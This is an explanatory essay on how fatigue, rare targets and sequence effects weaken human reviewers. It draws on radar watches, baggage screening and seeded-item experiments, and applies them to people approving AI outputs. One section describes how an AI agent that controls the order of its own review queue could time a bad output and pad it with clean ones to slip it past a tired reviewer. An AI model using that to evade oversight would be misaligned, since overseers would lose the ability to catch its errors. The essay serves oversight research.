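# Reviewer Fatigue and Sequence Effects in Human Oversight of AI

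## How review in sequence works and how it can go wrong

Human oversight of an AI system often takes the form of sequential review, in which a person looks at the system's outputs one at a time and approves or rejects each. The outputs might be replies to customers, changes to a program, or requests to run a command on somebody's computer. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines such oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor what a system does and intervene when they see a risk. Radar operators, baggage screeners, radiologists, judges and examiners also make long runs of similar decisions, and psychologists have worried since the 1940s that people get worse at this kind of work as it goes on. A related worry is that the verdict on one item depends partly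 on the items before it.

Suppose a person reviews sixty outputs from an AI system in one sitting. Fifty-nine are fine, and one is bad, such as a change to a program that quietly switches off a security check. The person is the *reviewer*, the ordered list of outputs is the *queue*, and a *bad item* is any output the reviewer should reject, whether it resulted from error or intent. The reviewer doesn't know how many bad items the queue contains, if any.

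### Catch rate, false alarms and prevalence

Each decision can end in four ways. The reviewer can reject a bad item (a catch, which psychologists call a "hit") or approve it (a miss). The reviewer can also approve a good item, which is correct, or reject it (a false alarm). Psychologists call the correct approval a "correct rejection" because the observer has rejected the idea that there was anything to find.

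The *catch rate* is the share of bad items that the reviewer rejects, and the *miss rate* is the remainder. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of good items that the reviewer rejects. *Prevalence* is the share of the queue that is bad, here one in sixty, or about 1.7%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower figure, well below 1%, for cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

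When few outputs are faulty, accuracy is close to useless as a measure of review. If one output in sixty is faulty, a reviewer who approves them all without reading them is 98% accurate but has a catch rate of zero. The catch rate is no better on its own, since a reviewer can reach 100% by rejecting everything.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to the perception of faint signals, separates a reviewer's ability to tell bad items from good ones from their willingness to reject. Every item gives the reviewer some evidence that something is wrong. Bad items give more on average, but the two groups overlap because some good outputs look odd and some bad ones look clean. The reviewer sets a cut-off and rejects any item whose evidence exceeds it.

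*Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average good item and the average bad item on this scale of evidence, in units of standard deviation (the usual measure of spread). It measures how well the reviewer tells good from bad. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the cut-off, counted from the midpoint between those two averages. It measures how much evidence the reviewer wants before rejecting. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas, which in the terms used here are:

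d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z takes a percentage and gives the point that has that percentage of the area under the bell curve to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1. Similarly, z(16%) is about −1.

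A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer can't tell bad items from good ones. A c of 0 means no lean, a positive c means a lean towards approving, and a negative c means a lean towards rejecting. The signs depend on which answer counts as "yes". Here "yes" means "reject", so a low criterion makes the reviewer more likely to reject. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) applies the same formulas to people who judge with an AI's help, but "yes" there means confirming a match, so a low criterion makes them more likely to accept.

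Suppose that, over many sittings, a reviewer who is fresh catches 80% of bad items and raises false alarms on 10% of good ones. Since z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28, d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1, and c is about 0.2. Late in a sitting, the same reviewer catches only 60% of bad items, but the false-alarm rate has dropped to about 3%. The z values are now 0.25 and −1.87, so d′ is still about 2.1, while c has risen to about 0.8. The reviewer can still tell good items from bad as well as before, but now needs more evidence to object.

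In the queue of sixty, a fresh reviewer would reject about six of the fifty-nine good outputs, and a reviewer late in the sequence would reject about two. Overall accuracy rises from roughly 90% to 96%, but the chance of missing the one bad item doubles from 20% to 40%. Someone who tracked only accuracy would conclude that the reviewer had improved.

A 60% catch rate can have other causes. The last two rows below, calculated with the same formulas, show a reviewer whose discrimination has worsened and a reviewer who reads as well as before but approves a quarter of the items without looking.

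| State of the reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Wants more evidence before rejecting | 60% | 3% | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Tells good from bad less well | 60% | 24% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Approves a quarter of items unread | 60% | 7.5% | 1.7 | 0.6 |

These reviewers need different help. If the criterion has moved, an organisation can try to move it back by telling reviewers to flag anything doubtful, reducing the penalty for false alarms, or reminding them that bad items do turn up. None of that helps a reviewer who can no longer tell good items from bad. If urged to reject more, that person will catch a few more bad items but also reject many more good ones. They need rest, more time per item, better information or a second reviewer. A reviewer who skips items needs a remedy that gets the items read. Stanislaw and Todorov mention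 quality-control inspectors in factories, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The usual cause is a moved criterion, and the remedies for that would fail if the cause were lost sensitivity.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that the same split suits people who check AI outputs for errors and unfairness. However, the criterion does not affect d′ only if the evidence from good items and from bad items follows normal distributions with equal variance, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal variance particularly doubtful for some tasks.

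d′ is also hard to estimate from few bad items. A reviewer who faces one bad item catches either 0% or 100% of them, and z is infinite for both figures. A common correction adds one half to the number of catches and one to the number of bad items, and does the same for false alarms and good items. One catch out of one then becomes 75%, and one miss out of one becomes 25%. This keeps the formula working, but estimating a reviewer's d′ still takes many queues or many bad items, not a single sitting like this one.

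Lost sensitivity is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion when false alarms are rare from the start. Analysts tell the two apart by the false-alarm rate, which should rise when sensitivity is lost and fall when the criterion becomes stricter. But as *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains, a false-alarm rate that starts near zero can barely fall. When the catch rate drops and the false-alarm rate stays the same, the calculated sensitivity (d′) falls even if only the criterion changed. This problem will affect any study of people who approve nearly everything an AI system shows them.

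### What can shift a reviewer's judgement

Several effects could change a reviewer's verdicts over the course of a queue, and the names for them overlap in everyday use.

The *vigilance decrement* is a fall in detection as time on a monitoring task grows. The term does not imply a particular cause. Klein and Feltmate (2025) list possible causes in *The vigilance decrement*: lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion, or spells in which the watcher looks away or thinks about something else. *Habituation* is a weakening response to a repeated prompt. It depends more on the number of repetitions than on elapsed time, so the twentieth identical dialog box may get less attention than the first even if all twenty appeared within five minutes.

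The *low-prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* gives two possible reasons: people demand more evidence before they call something a target, and they stop searching too early. The effect depends on how rare targets are, not on how long the reviewer has been working. But a reviewer with no other information learns how rare bad items are by working through the queue, so the effect can build up over a sitting and look a lot like tiredness.

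Other effects come from the item or decision just before. *Serial dependence* pulls the present judgement towards what the person has just seen, which *Investigating the effect of response autocorrelation on n-back analyses of serial dependence* likens to taking a weighted average of past and present. A slightly suspicious output that follows several clean ones would then look cleaner than it is. *Alternation bias* is a tendency to make the opposite decision from the previous one, whatever the item's merits, so a reviewer who has just rejected something is readier to approve the next item. A bad item is therefore most likely to be approved after clean outputs if serial dependence dominates, but after a rejection if alternation bias does.

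*Acquiescence* is a tendency to agree whatever the content. *Automation bias* is accepting a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) counts automation bias among the biases that hinder people who supervise AI agents (systems that carry out many steps of a task on their own). Both tendencies can be at full strength on the first item, so they become sequence problems only if they grow as the reviewer tires or as approvals pile up.

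### Fatigue, neighbouring items and earned trust

Mitchell and colleagues also use the phrase "approval fatigue" for when users repeatedly approve an agent's prompts and stop paying close attention to them. The phrase doesn't distinguish between several possible explanations. For example, a falling catch rate on a coding agent's permission prompts could be due to tiredness, habituation, or a growing and perhaps sensible trust in the agent.

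Time-on-task effects depend on how long a reviewer has been working, or how many items they have reviewed since their last break. To isolate these effects, a researcher can shuffle the queue for every reviewer. If reviewers still do worse on the fifty-fifth item than on the fifth, the items themselves can't be the reason, because on average the same kinds of item appear in both positions. To test for effects of the preceding items, a researcher can replace item twenty-nine and see whether the verdict on item thirty changes.

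Earned trust is different because it can be correct. A reviewer who has checked a system's work for months and found almost nothing wrong has good reason to demand more evidence before objecting. Gaube and colleagues use the term *appropriate reliance* for stepping in on errors while trusting a system that works well. A break should reduce fatigue, but it gives the reviewer no reason to change a well-founded opinion of the system. Klein and Feltmate describe a similar account of the vigilance decrement, in which part of the decline occurs because watchers expect too many targets at first and then report fewer as they learn how many there really are.

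Signal detection theory gives a figure for how much trust would justify a given shift. A reviewer who weighs costs sensibly rejects an item when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a bad item as from a good one, where

β = (odds that an item is good) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Under the bell-curve assumptions, the natural logarithm of β equals d′ × c. In the example, β is about 1.6 for the fresh reviewer and about 5.6 for the late one, which is 3.5 times as high. If the costs haven't changed, a reviewer should make exactly this shift after learning that the odds against a bad item are 3.5 times as long as they first thought, for example if they began by expecting one bad item in ten and now expect about one in thirty-two. So the catch rate alone can't show whether a drop from 80% to 60% reflects a failure of attention or good judgement.

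How much a run of good outputs should reassure a reviewer depends on how the queue was put together and what the reviewer knows about it. If the reviewer doesn't know the system's fault rate, forty good outputs in a row are evidence that the rate is low. If the reviewer already knows the rate, and faults occur independently, those forty outputs carry no information about the forty-first. If the reviewer knows that exactly one output in a queue of sixty is bad, then after forty good ones the chance that the next is bad has tripled from one in sixty to one in twenty, and the reviewer should look harder.

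### When the party under review sets the order

This reasoning assumes that nobody arranged the queue to influence the reviewer's decisions. That is a fair assumption for most older kinds of review, such as mammogram screening, where nobody sorts the images to get a tumour past the radiologist.

An AI agent, by contrast, may decide when to ask for permission, how to divide a job into steps, and which output to submit next, and so set much of the order in which its own work is reviewed. Mitchell and colleagues raise the possibility of a feedback loop in which training reinforces degraded oversight. A system trained on people's approvals could drift towards whatever sequence tends to win them, even without any plan to deceive. A system that did aim to get something past its reviewer could choose the order for that purpose.

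When the order is random, a reviewer is as likely to see a bad item while fresh as while tired, and the items around it are a random draw from the rest of the queue. A party that controls the order can choose when the reviewer sees the bad item and which items surround it. It can also supply a run of good outputs to earn the reviewer's trust, which makes forty clean outputs much weaker evidence about the forty-first. How far such a party could lower the catch rate, compared with a random order, depends on how large these effects are in people doing real work, whether anyone can predict them well enough to exploit them, and how often they make a reviewer more suspicious instead of less.

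## Radar watches and the first tests of fading attention

Some of the first measurements of people getting worse at a monitoring task date from the Second World War. Radar observers on British aircraft patrolling the Bay of Biscay watched a screen for the small blips of German U-boats. They had long training and every reason to do well, but according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, from the National Academies Press, they missed more blips as a watch went on, leaving U-boats free to attack Allied ships.

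Early in 1944, scientists at Coastal Command, the part of the Royal Air Force that hunted submarines from the air, looked for this decline in operational records. The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) describes their method. They counted the radar contacts that operators made at each stage of a watch and compared the counts with the number of watches that lasted that long. The two figures would fall at the same rate if operators stayed equally good throughout. Efficiency peaked after about 15 minutes, dropped quickly, and stayed low after about 40, while the average watch at the time lasted well over an hour.

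These records covered the contacts that operators made, not the U-boats they missed, so the result holds only if targets were as common late in a watch as early. The original report also gives few details of its method and doesn't state the number of participants, as Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) note in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*.

### Mackworth's Clock Test

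The Royal Air Force also asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he built a laboratory version of the radar watch. Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes a six-inch pointer that moved round a plain white face, one equal step every second. Now and then the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the watcher had to report it. Shalev gives twelve double jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about twelve per half-hour. At either rate, the prevalence of double jumps was 1% or a little less.

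The National Academies Press chapter reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour of a two-hour watch, then declined more slowly until the end. Other tasks produced steeper declines. Klein and Feltmate redraw three curves from different laboratories. In one, the detection rate falls from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it falls from around 70% to just above 50%, over 80 minutes in one case and two hours in the other.

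Mackworth also varied the conditions. People who took a 30-minute break after their first half-hour recovered completely. Another group did worse overall because they were waiting for a telephone message while they watched, but their detection rose sharply when the message came after an hour and urged them to try harder. A third group had a second display showing an aircraft, and were told in advance to be on high alert and expect more signals while the aircraft crossed a danger zone. This made no difference. The call may have helped because it broke the monotony rather than because of what the caller said, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

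Mackworth advised that nobody should do such work for more than 30 minutes at a stretch. The Coastal Command scientists recommended the same limit, but the Command chose to change its radar operators every 45 minutes. Other fields later set their own limits, including cervical screening (breaks every 10 to 15 minutes) and airport baggage checks.

Researchers ran many more such experiments over the next two decades. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals. The decline in detection was essentially complete by about 35 minutes. It was small for stationary signals and larger for moving ones, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes as well as fading attention. Teichner also thought none of the available studies met a reasonable standard. Few researchers had properly measured how well participants could detect the signal before the watch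 began, and most had given them hardly any practice. Many averaged their results over periods of 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the steepest part of the decline.

### When sensitivity falls and when only the criterion moves

Later experimenters varied the features of the task one at a time. The *event rate*, which is how often anything appears, whether or not it is a target, matters a great deal. People miss more targets when events come quickly, and their detection usually falls more steeply over the watch. The National Academies Press chapter cites several experiments in which faster events still made people worse at detecting targets when researchers held prevalence constant. Controlling prevalence matters because adding harmless events without adding targets makes targets a smaller share of the total, so the low-prevalence effect might otherwise explain the result.

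Whether people lose sensitivity or just become more reluctant to report a target depends partly on the comparison they have to make. In a *simultaneous* task, they can see everything they need to decide at once, as when someone looks for one disc that is larger than the discs beside it. In a *successive* task, they must compare each item with a remembered standard, for example to notice that a tone is slightly louder than usual. When Raja Parasuraman analysed the existing experiments by task type and event rate in 1979, he found that sensitivity fell only in successive tasks with a high event rate, roughly one event every 2.5 seconds or faster, and not in all of those.

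Parasuraman then tested the idea on people who listened to sounds for 45 minutes, at either 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise (simultaneous), and others for a small rise in the loudness of a repeated tone (successive). Catches and false alarms both declined in all four groups, the usual sign of a stricter criterion. Sensitivity declined only in the group that judged loudness at the fast rate. A 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun fits the pattern. They showed people a row of six discs every two seconds, which made the task simultaneous and the rate fast. Sensitivity (d′) held steady while the criterion became stricter, more so when targets were rare.

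Parasuraman attributed the decline to the load on memory, but Klein and Feltmate aren't sure. In the loudness task, the target is nearly identical to a sound the listener has already heard hundreds of times, so habituation to that sound could also dull the response to the target. A noise burst containing a tone is less similar to the bursts without one, so habituation to those bursts might not affect the response to the tone.

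In 1995, See and colleagues published a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) that made loss of sensitivity look much more common. It covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, and in the vast majority of them sensitivity was lower at the end of the watch than at the start. The median effect size was 0.55, where 0 would mean no change. Event rate still mattered, but its effect depended on the task. For successive judgements of sensory qualities such as brightness and loudness, the predicted loss rose from near zero at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at the fastest. For simultaneous judgements of symbols such as digits, it rose from near zero to about 0.5. In the other two combinations of judgement and material, faster events slightly reduced the loss.

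Some of this loss may be an illusion because, as the first section explained, a stricter criterion can look like lost sensitivity when false alarms are near zero from the start. Thomson and colleagues tested this in 2016 by asking people to pick out words for four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects, which people rarely mistake for animals. For a second group, some of the other words named animals without four legs, which produced enough false alarms for a fall to be detectable. When the researchers compared responses to the real targets with responses to these decoys, they found that the criterion had become stricter but sensitivity had not changed.

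In 2021, McCarley and Yamani instead varied the strength of the signal and compared early with late performance across the whole range. They found all three kinds of decline: lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion, and more lapses, in which people failed to respond at all. But when other researchers applied the same method to a large existing dataset in 2022, lapses accounted for the apparent loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to rule out lost sensitivity altogether, and they want the 1979 and 1995 analyses redone with methods that avoid these artefacts. There is much stronger evidence for the stricter criterion, which appears in nearly every kind of vigilance task.

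### Overload, boredom or a biological limit

According to *resource theory*, monitoring is hard mental work that uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the brain can restore it. This would explain why fast events and memory load make detection worse, and why Mackworth's half-hour break worked. The theory also fits an experiment by Fisk and Schneider (1981), who trained people over several hundred trials until they could spot the target almost without effort. Their detection then stayed stable throughout the watch, while detection declined among people who still had to concentrate.

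The rival explanation is that the work is too dull. When people have little to do, they become less alert and their minds wander. If so, giving them more to do should sometimes help, which a simple shortage of resources would not easily explain. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge cites a 1959 experiment in which Bakan gave watch-keepers an extra job that kept them attentive, and they missed fewer signals. Adams and his associates had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours and found little or no decline, though their subjects missed many signals throughout.

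The telephone call supports the same conclusion. If an hour of watching had emptied a store of attention, a message shouldn't have refilled it. A defender of resource theory could reply that the message persuaded people to spend what they had left. Short interruptions are also hard for the theory to explain. Jenkins found in 1958 that 30-second pauses every five minutes greatly reduced the decline, so the store would have to refill very quickly.

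Extra stimulation does not always help, though. When Jerison had people watch three displays instead of one, their performance dropped from the first signal. Loeb and colleagues found that more mental work helped only up to a fairly low level, beyond which the decline returned. So boredom could hurt performance when there is too little work, and overload could hurt it when there is too much.

Neither explanation accounts well for why the criterion in particular should become stricter. Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 studies supports the idea from the first section that watchers adjust as they learn how rare targets are. But learning can't be the full explanation, because Mackworth's subjects recovered fully after a half-hour break, which gave them no new information about how common targets were.

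In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) argue that attention may have a biological limit that training and motivation cannot raise. They cite a recent review of occupational studies in which performance declined within 5 to 15 minutes among lifeguards and workers in military, healthcare, nuclear and air traffic jobs. They also note that caffeine and the stimulant modafinil reduce the decline but do not eliminate it, and that even experienced meditators eventually get worse.

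This is decent evidence that the decline is widespread, but it doesn't establish a ceiling. Falling alertness, for instance, could also explain the result for caffeine and modafinil. Sharpe and colleagues also cite effect sizes often above 0.70 as evidence that time on task accounts for most of the variation in performance. But their measure, partial eta squared, excludes other sources of variation, such as stable differences between people, so the real share could be much smaller. They accept that the question is open. Klein and Feltmate doubt that it has a single answer, and expect several causes to operate together, in proportions that vary with the task.

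### Radar operators at work

Almost all research on the vigilance decrement comes from laboratories. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 studies of it in the medical database Medline, but found only four that had looked for it in people doing their real jobs. Two of the four, including the 1944 Coastal Command analysis, concern radar, and their findings conflict.

In the other, from 1995, Pigeau and colleagues studied 16 surveillance operators at NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada. They mixed simulated aircraft into the live air traffic on the operators' screens and found no vigilance decrement. The simulated aircraft were an early use of *seeded items*, known targets that a researcher or employer places among the real ones. Seeding removes the main weakness of the 1944 study, because the researchers know exactly what there was to find. But a modest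 decline could easily go undetected in a study of 16 people, and the NORAD operators had different equipment and targets from the wartime operators. The result shows that a long radar watch need not produce a marked decline, but it doesn't establish whether the wartime operators' attention declined.

### When the reviewer sets the pace

The Clock Test differs from most review of AI outputs because its signal, the double jump, lasts only a moment, and a distracted watcher cannot go back to it. A reviewer whose attention drifts for ten seconds loses some time but needn't miss anything, because the document is still on the screen. Donald Broadbent, a leading vigilance researcher, concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals stay in view.

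The reviewer also controls the event rate. Someone who spends 30 seconds on each output handles two a minute. The slowest rate in the 1995 meta-analysis was about five a minute, and the predicted loss of sensitivity for simultaneous judgements of symbols was already near zero at that rate. Applying this result to reviewers is an extrapolation, since spotting a digit is very different from finding a flaw in a page of text. A reviewer who decides when the next item appears can also look away at any time, whereas Scerbo and colleagues found that people did worse when events came at irregular intervals, because they could never safely look away.

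Specialists who read up to 200 women's mammograms in a row did not detect fewer cancers as they went on. To explain this, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues point to several of the features above, as well as the variety of the images and the readers' own wish to reduce illness.

Self-pacing adds a risk that the Clock Test did not have, because the reviewer can hurry. A document may stay on the screen for an hour, but that doesn't help a reviewer who approves it after two seconds. Self-paced review can also still require comparison with a remembered standard. A reviewer who works from memory of what the user asked for has something closer to a successive task, while one who keeps the original instructions open beside the output has a simultaneous task.

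Sharpe and colleagues warn that AI tools turn people from active searchers into passive monitors of a system that rarely fails, which they consider about the worst possible use of human attention. This warning applies most directly to people who watch an agent's actions in real time instead of reviewing them in a queue. They can't set the pace, and a bad action may disappear from view within seconds, much as a blip did for the observers over the Bay of Biscay.

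## Airport baggage screening and threats that rarely appear

Baggage screening resembles the review of AI outputs more closely than a radar watch does. The X-ray image stays on the screen while the screener studies it, and the screener then clears the bag or rejects it, usually so that a colleague can search it by hand. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, put the usual time for this decision at around six seconds an image. In that time the screener looks for guns, knives, explosives and other prohibited items among objects that overlap and show through one another. Screeners reject some bags only because the clutter makes it impossible to rule out a threat. The search is also difficult because real threats almost never turn up.

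### Misses at 50% and 1% prevalence

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested whether rare targets are easier to miss, something radiologists had already wondered about. They showed volunteers artificial baggage images full of overlapping objects and asked whether each one contained a tool. Each image stayed on screen until the volunteer answered. Volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite this fourfold rise and note that simpler tasks, such as finding a T among Ls, give similar results.

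Experiments on rare targets need very long runs. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes one in which researchers collected 2,000 judgements at 2% prevalence, which gave only 40 chances to miss a target, and a few hundred at 50%. False alarms fell as misses rose, which suggests that observers adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a target.

People who answer "nothing there" hundreds of times may start to give that answer too fast, but this can't fully explain why they miss rare threats. Wolfe and Van Wert tested the explanation in a 2010 experiment, whose abstract Schneier (2010) reproduces in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, by putting a target in 98% of the bags. False alarms went up, as a shifted criterion would predict, but people did not speed up their "target present" answers, even though these were now the common ones.

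Even trained screeners detect threats less reliably when threats are rare. In a 2013 study, Wolfe and colleagues gave newly trained airport officers five sets of bags. Threats were plentiful in the fourth set and scarce in the others, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. The officers did better in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over into the fifth. Practice might explain part of that carry-over, since the fifth set came last.

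Wolfe also describes a study in which radiologists read 100 mammogram cases, half of them with cancer. When the researchers mixed such cases into a hospital's normal workload over many months, radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers, more than twice as many as in the 100-case test. The two readings differed in setting as well as prevalence, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

Checking identity cards is a better model for much AI review than baggage screening, because the checker compares two visible things instead of searching for a hidden object. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, asked 78 people, 24 of them with professional experience of checking cards, whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The share of mismatched pairs was 10%, 50% or 90%. Professionals and non-professionals alike were more likely to accept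 a mismatched pair when mismatches were rare, and more likely to reject a matching pair when matches were rare. Experience did not prevent these errors, though 24 professionals are too few to prove that it makes no difference.

### How rarity leads to misses

A person searching a bag looks at one object after another, tending to start with those that resemble the target, and decides whether each one is the target. If they don't find it, they eventually stop searching and clear the bag. When targets are rare, people can get worse at each of these steps.

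People stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Psychologists call the point at which a searcher gives up the *quitting threshold*. According to Donnelly and colleagues, it depends partly on the mistakes the searcher made on earlier images. With so few targets to miss, even a careless search nearly always ends in the right answer, so the searcher makes few mistakes that would prompt a longer look next time. Wolfe and Van Wert's model combines this lower quitting threshold with a stricter criterion for judging an object to be a target, so the searcher can look straight at a gun and decide it is probably a hairdryer.

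Rarity can also weaken what psychologists call *guidance*, the tendency to look first at objects that share the target's features. A screener who hasn't seen a knife for months may be slower to look at long, thin objects than one who has found several that day, and may never look at the part of the bag that contains the knife.

How well attention is guided to a target depends on how common that kind of target is, and a figure for overall prevalence can hide these differences. Mitroff and Biggs studied the records of a mobile game in which players screen bags for 78 illegal items. Players caught 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, but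 difficulty alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

How much each mechanism contributes depends on the task. In the identity-card experiments, researchers have repeatedly failed to find signs of early stopping, which makes sense when there are only two photographs to look at. The stricter criterion explains the errors in those experiments better.

Some of the shift is sensible. By the formula for β in the first section, a drop in prevalence from 50% to 1% makes the odds that an item is good 99 times as high. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, a reviewer with a d′ of 2.1 should tighten the criterion until the catch rate falls from about 85% to about 13%. Wolfe's volunteers shifted much less than that. But a missed bomb is far worse than an unnecessary bag search, and if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the criterion at 1% prevalence should be the same as at 50%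 prevalence with equally bad errors. The formula also doesn't account for whether the reviewer looked long enough to gather the evidence.

A reviewer with one bad AI output in a queue of sixty faces a prevalence of 1.7%, well within the range where these experiments find that people miss more targets. The reviewer will probably read less of each output before approving it, give odd passages the benefit of the doubt, and look mainly for the kinds of fault that have come up before. A reviewer who often rejects outputs for clumsy formatting may seem alert but be badly prepared to notice the rare change that disables a security check. These predictions are extrapolated from experiments with pictures to the review of text and code, where a single item can take minutes rather than seconds.

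How often people expect a target also depends on their recent experience. Chen and Howe report that the benefit of a burst of frequent targets wears off within a few dozen images, so a reviewer's standards could drift noticeably within a single queue of sixty items.

### Remedies that failed

Researchers have tried to reduce misses by making people slow down. Wolfe's group forced searchers to wait before they could answer, but this did not reduce misses in difficult searches. Kunar and colleagues showed half the objects in each display first and the rest a second later, hoping people would search each half properly. Participants missed just as many rare targets, whether the two halves occupied separate areas or the same one.

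*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several other attempts to reduce the effect. Eye-tracking software that showed people which areas they hadn't yet looked at made no difference. Filming people improved their detection in general but didn't narrow the gap between rare and common targets. Adding a second searcher produced mixed results. In Wolfe's experiments, when one person missed a target, the other tended to miss it too.

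Letting people correct their last answer looked more promising. In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff found that this eliminated the low-prevalence effect, which suggested that people had seen the targets but pressed the wrong key out of habit. Other laboratories did not get the same result in harder searches, as Peltier and Becker (2017) recount in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. A correction button does catch the slips of the hand that happen in easy, fast tasks.

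Taylor and colleagues eliminated the low-prevalence effect by asking people to pick out the object that most resembled the target, whether or not a target was there. But this method flags an object in every bag. When other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the chosen object was the target, the effect came back. People apparently find the right object and then wrongly decide it isn't the target.

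Schwark and colleagues falsely told volunteers that they had missed a target on 20% of the images they had correctly cleared. The volunteers then caught more real targets but also raised more false alarms.

Peltier and Becker suggested choosing better searchers instead of trying to improve the existing ones. They tested 141 students and found that visual memory, vigilance, control of attention, introversion and performance when targets were common together explained more than half of the variation in how well the students found rare targets. Students who did well also tended to search for longer before giving up.

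### Adding known targets to the queue

If people miss targets because they expect few, an organisation can add more targets. Wolfe's group found that including a frequent tool helped people find a different, rare tool, but putting a water bottle in 44% of the bags did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. In another experiment, volunteers searched 1,000 bags at 2% prevalence, interrupted by ten bursts of 40 bags. Half the bags in each burst held a target, and volunteers were told whether they had answered correctly. They then missed no more targets in the low-prevalence stretches than in the bursts, though their false alarms rose and d′ stayed about the same. Later studies of airport officers and of specialists who read cervical smears found that bursts also improved d′.

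Becker and colleagues asked whether seeded items would work as well if they were scattered through the queue. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among eleven Ls drawn to resemble it. Each student did one block of 250 displays, with a T in 10% of them and no feedback, and one block with 50 extra displays added. For 50 of the students, every extra display contained a T and appeared at a random point. For the other 52, the extra displays came in a single burst halfway through, and half contained a T. After each extra display, the students saw the correct answer for three seconds, with a red circle round the T if there was one.

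The researchers scored only the ordinary displays. Students caught more targets in the blocks with extras, and scattering the extras worked about as well as showing them in a burst. False alarms stayed at around 2% or less in every condition. Students also took longer to decide that there was no target, an average of 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76, which suggests that they searched more thoroughly. The scattered extras raised the actual share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%.

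The second experiment tested whether the benefit extends to targets unlike the seeded ones. The 160 students looked for a T or an O, each present in 10% of the ordinary displays, and the researchers varied how many of the 50 seeds were of each letter. When all the seeds were of one letter, students became much better at finding that letter and no better at finding the other. When a letter made up only a fifth of the seeds, students became slightly better at finding it.

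In a third experiment, Becker and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 students, using displays of 24 letters and seeds that were 80% one letter and 20% the other. The catch rate rose from 68% to 76%. The students looked sooner at letters that resembled the commonly seeded target, and the share of targets they never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. They did not look at more letters before giving up, and they were no better at recognising a target once they had looked at it. Here the seeds worked by guiding where the students looked, although the longer search times in the other experiments suggest that people sometimes raise their quitting threshold too.

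The last experiment removed the feedback for some of its 81 students. Seeds still helped, so most of the benefit seems to come from making targets appear more common. Across both groups, the catch rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the commonly seeded letter and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the rarely seeded one, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. Detection of the rarely seeded letter improved reliably only among students who got feedback. Becker and colleagues recommend feedback partly because people miss about 30% of the seeds without it, and the seeds they miss can't change their expectations.

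They attribute the results to better sensitivity, since catches rose and false alarms didn't. But false alarms were too rare for them to calculate d′, so a looser criterion could also explain the increase in catches.

In Chen and Howe's earlier experiments, good and bad items were harder to tell apart. The experiments compared seeding with the double screening that Australian breast clinics use, in which two people read each image independently and a third settles disagreements. In the seeded version, only one person read each real image. The time saved went to reading extra images that always contained a target, which raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. Reviewers then checked anything the reader had flagged. Participants knew about the extra images and why they were there, as radiologists would also need to.

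In Chen and Howe's first experiment, the target was a faint T on a noisy background. Seeding probably raised both the catch rate and the false alarm rate, and the evidence that it improved sensitivity was weak. The second experiment used blurred discs as "tumours" and sharp-edged discs as harmless lumps. The catch rate rose again, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity did not improve. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

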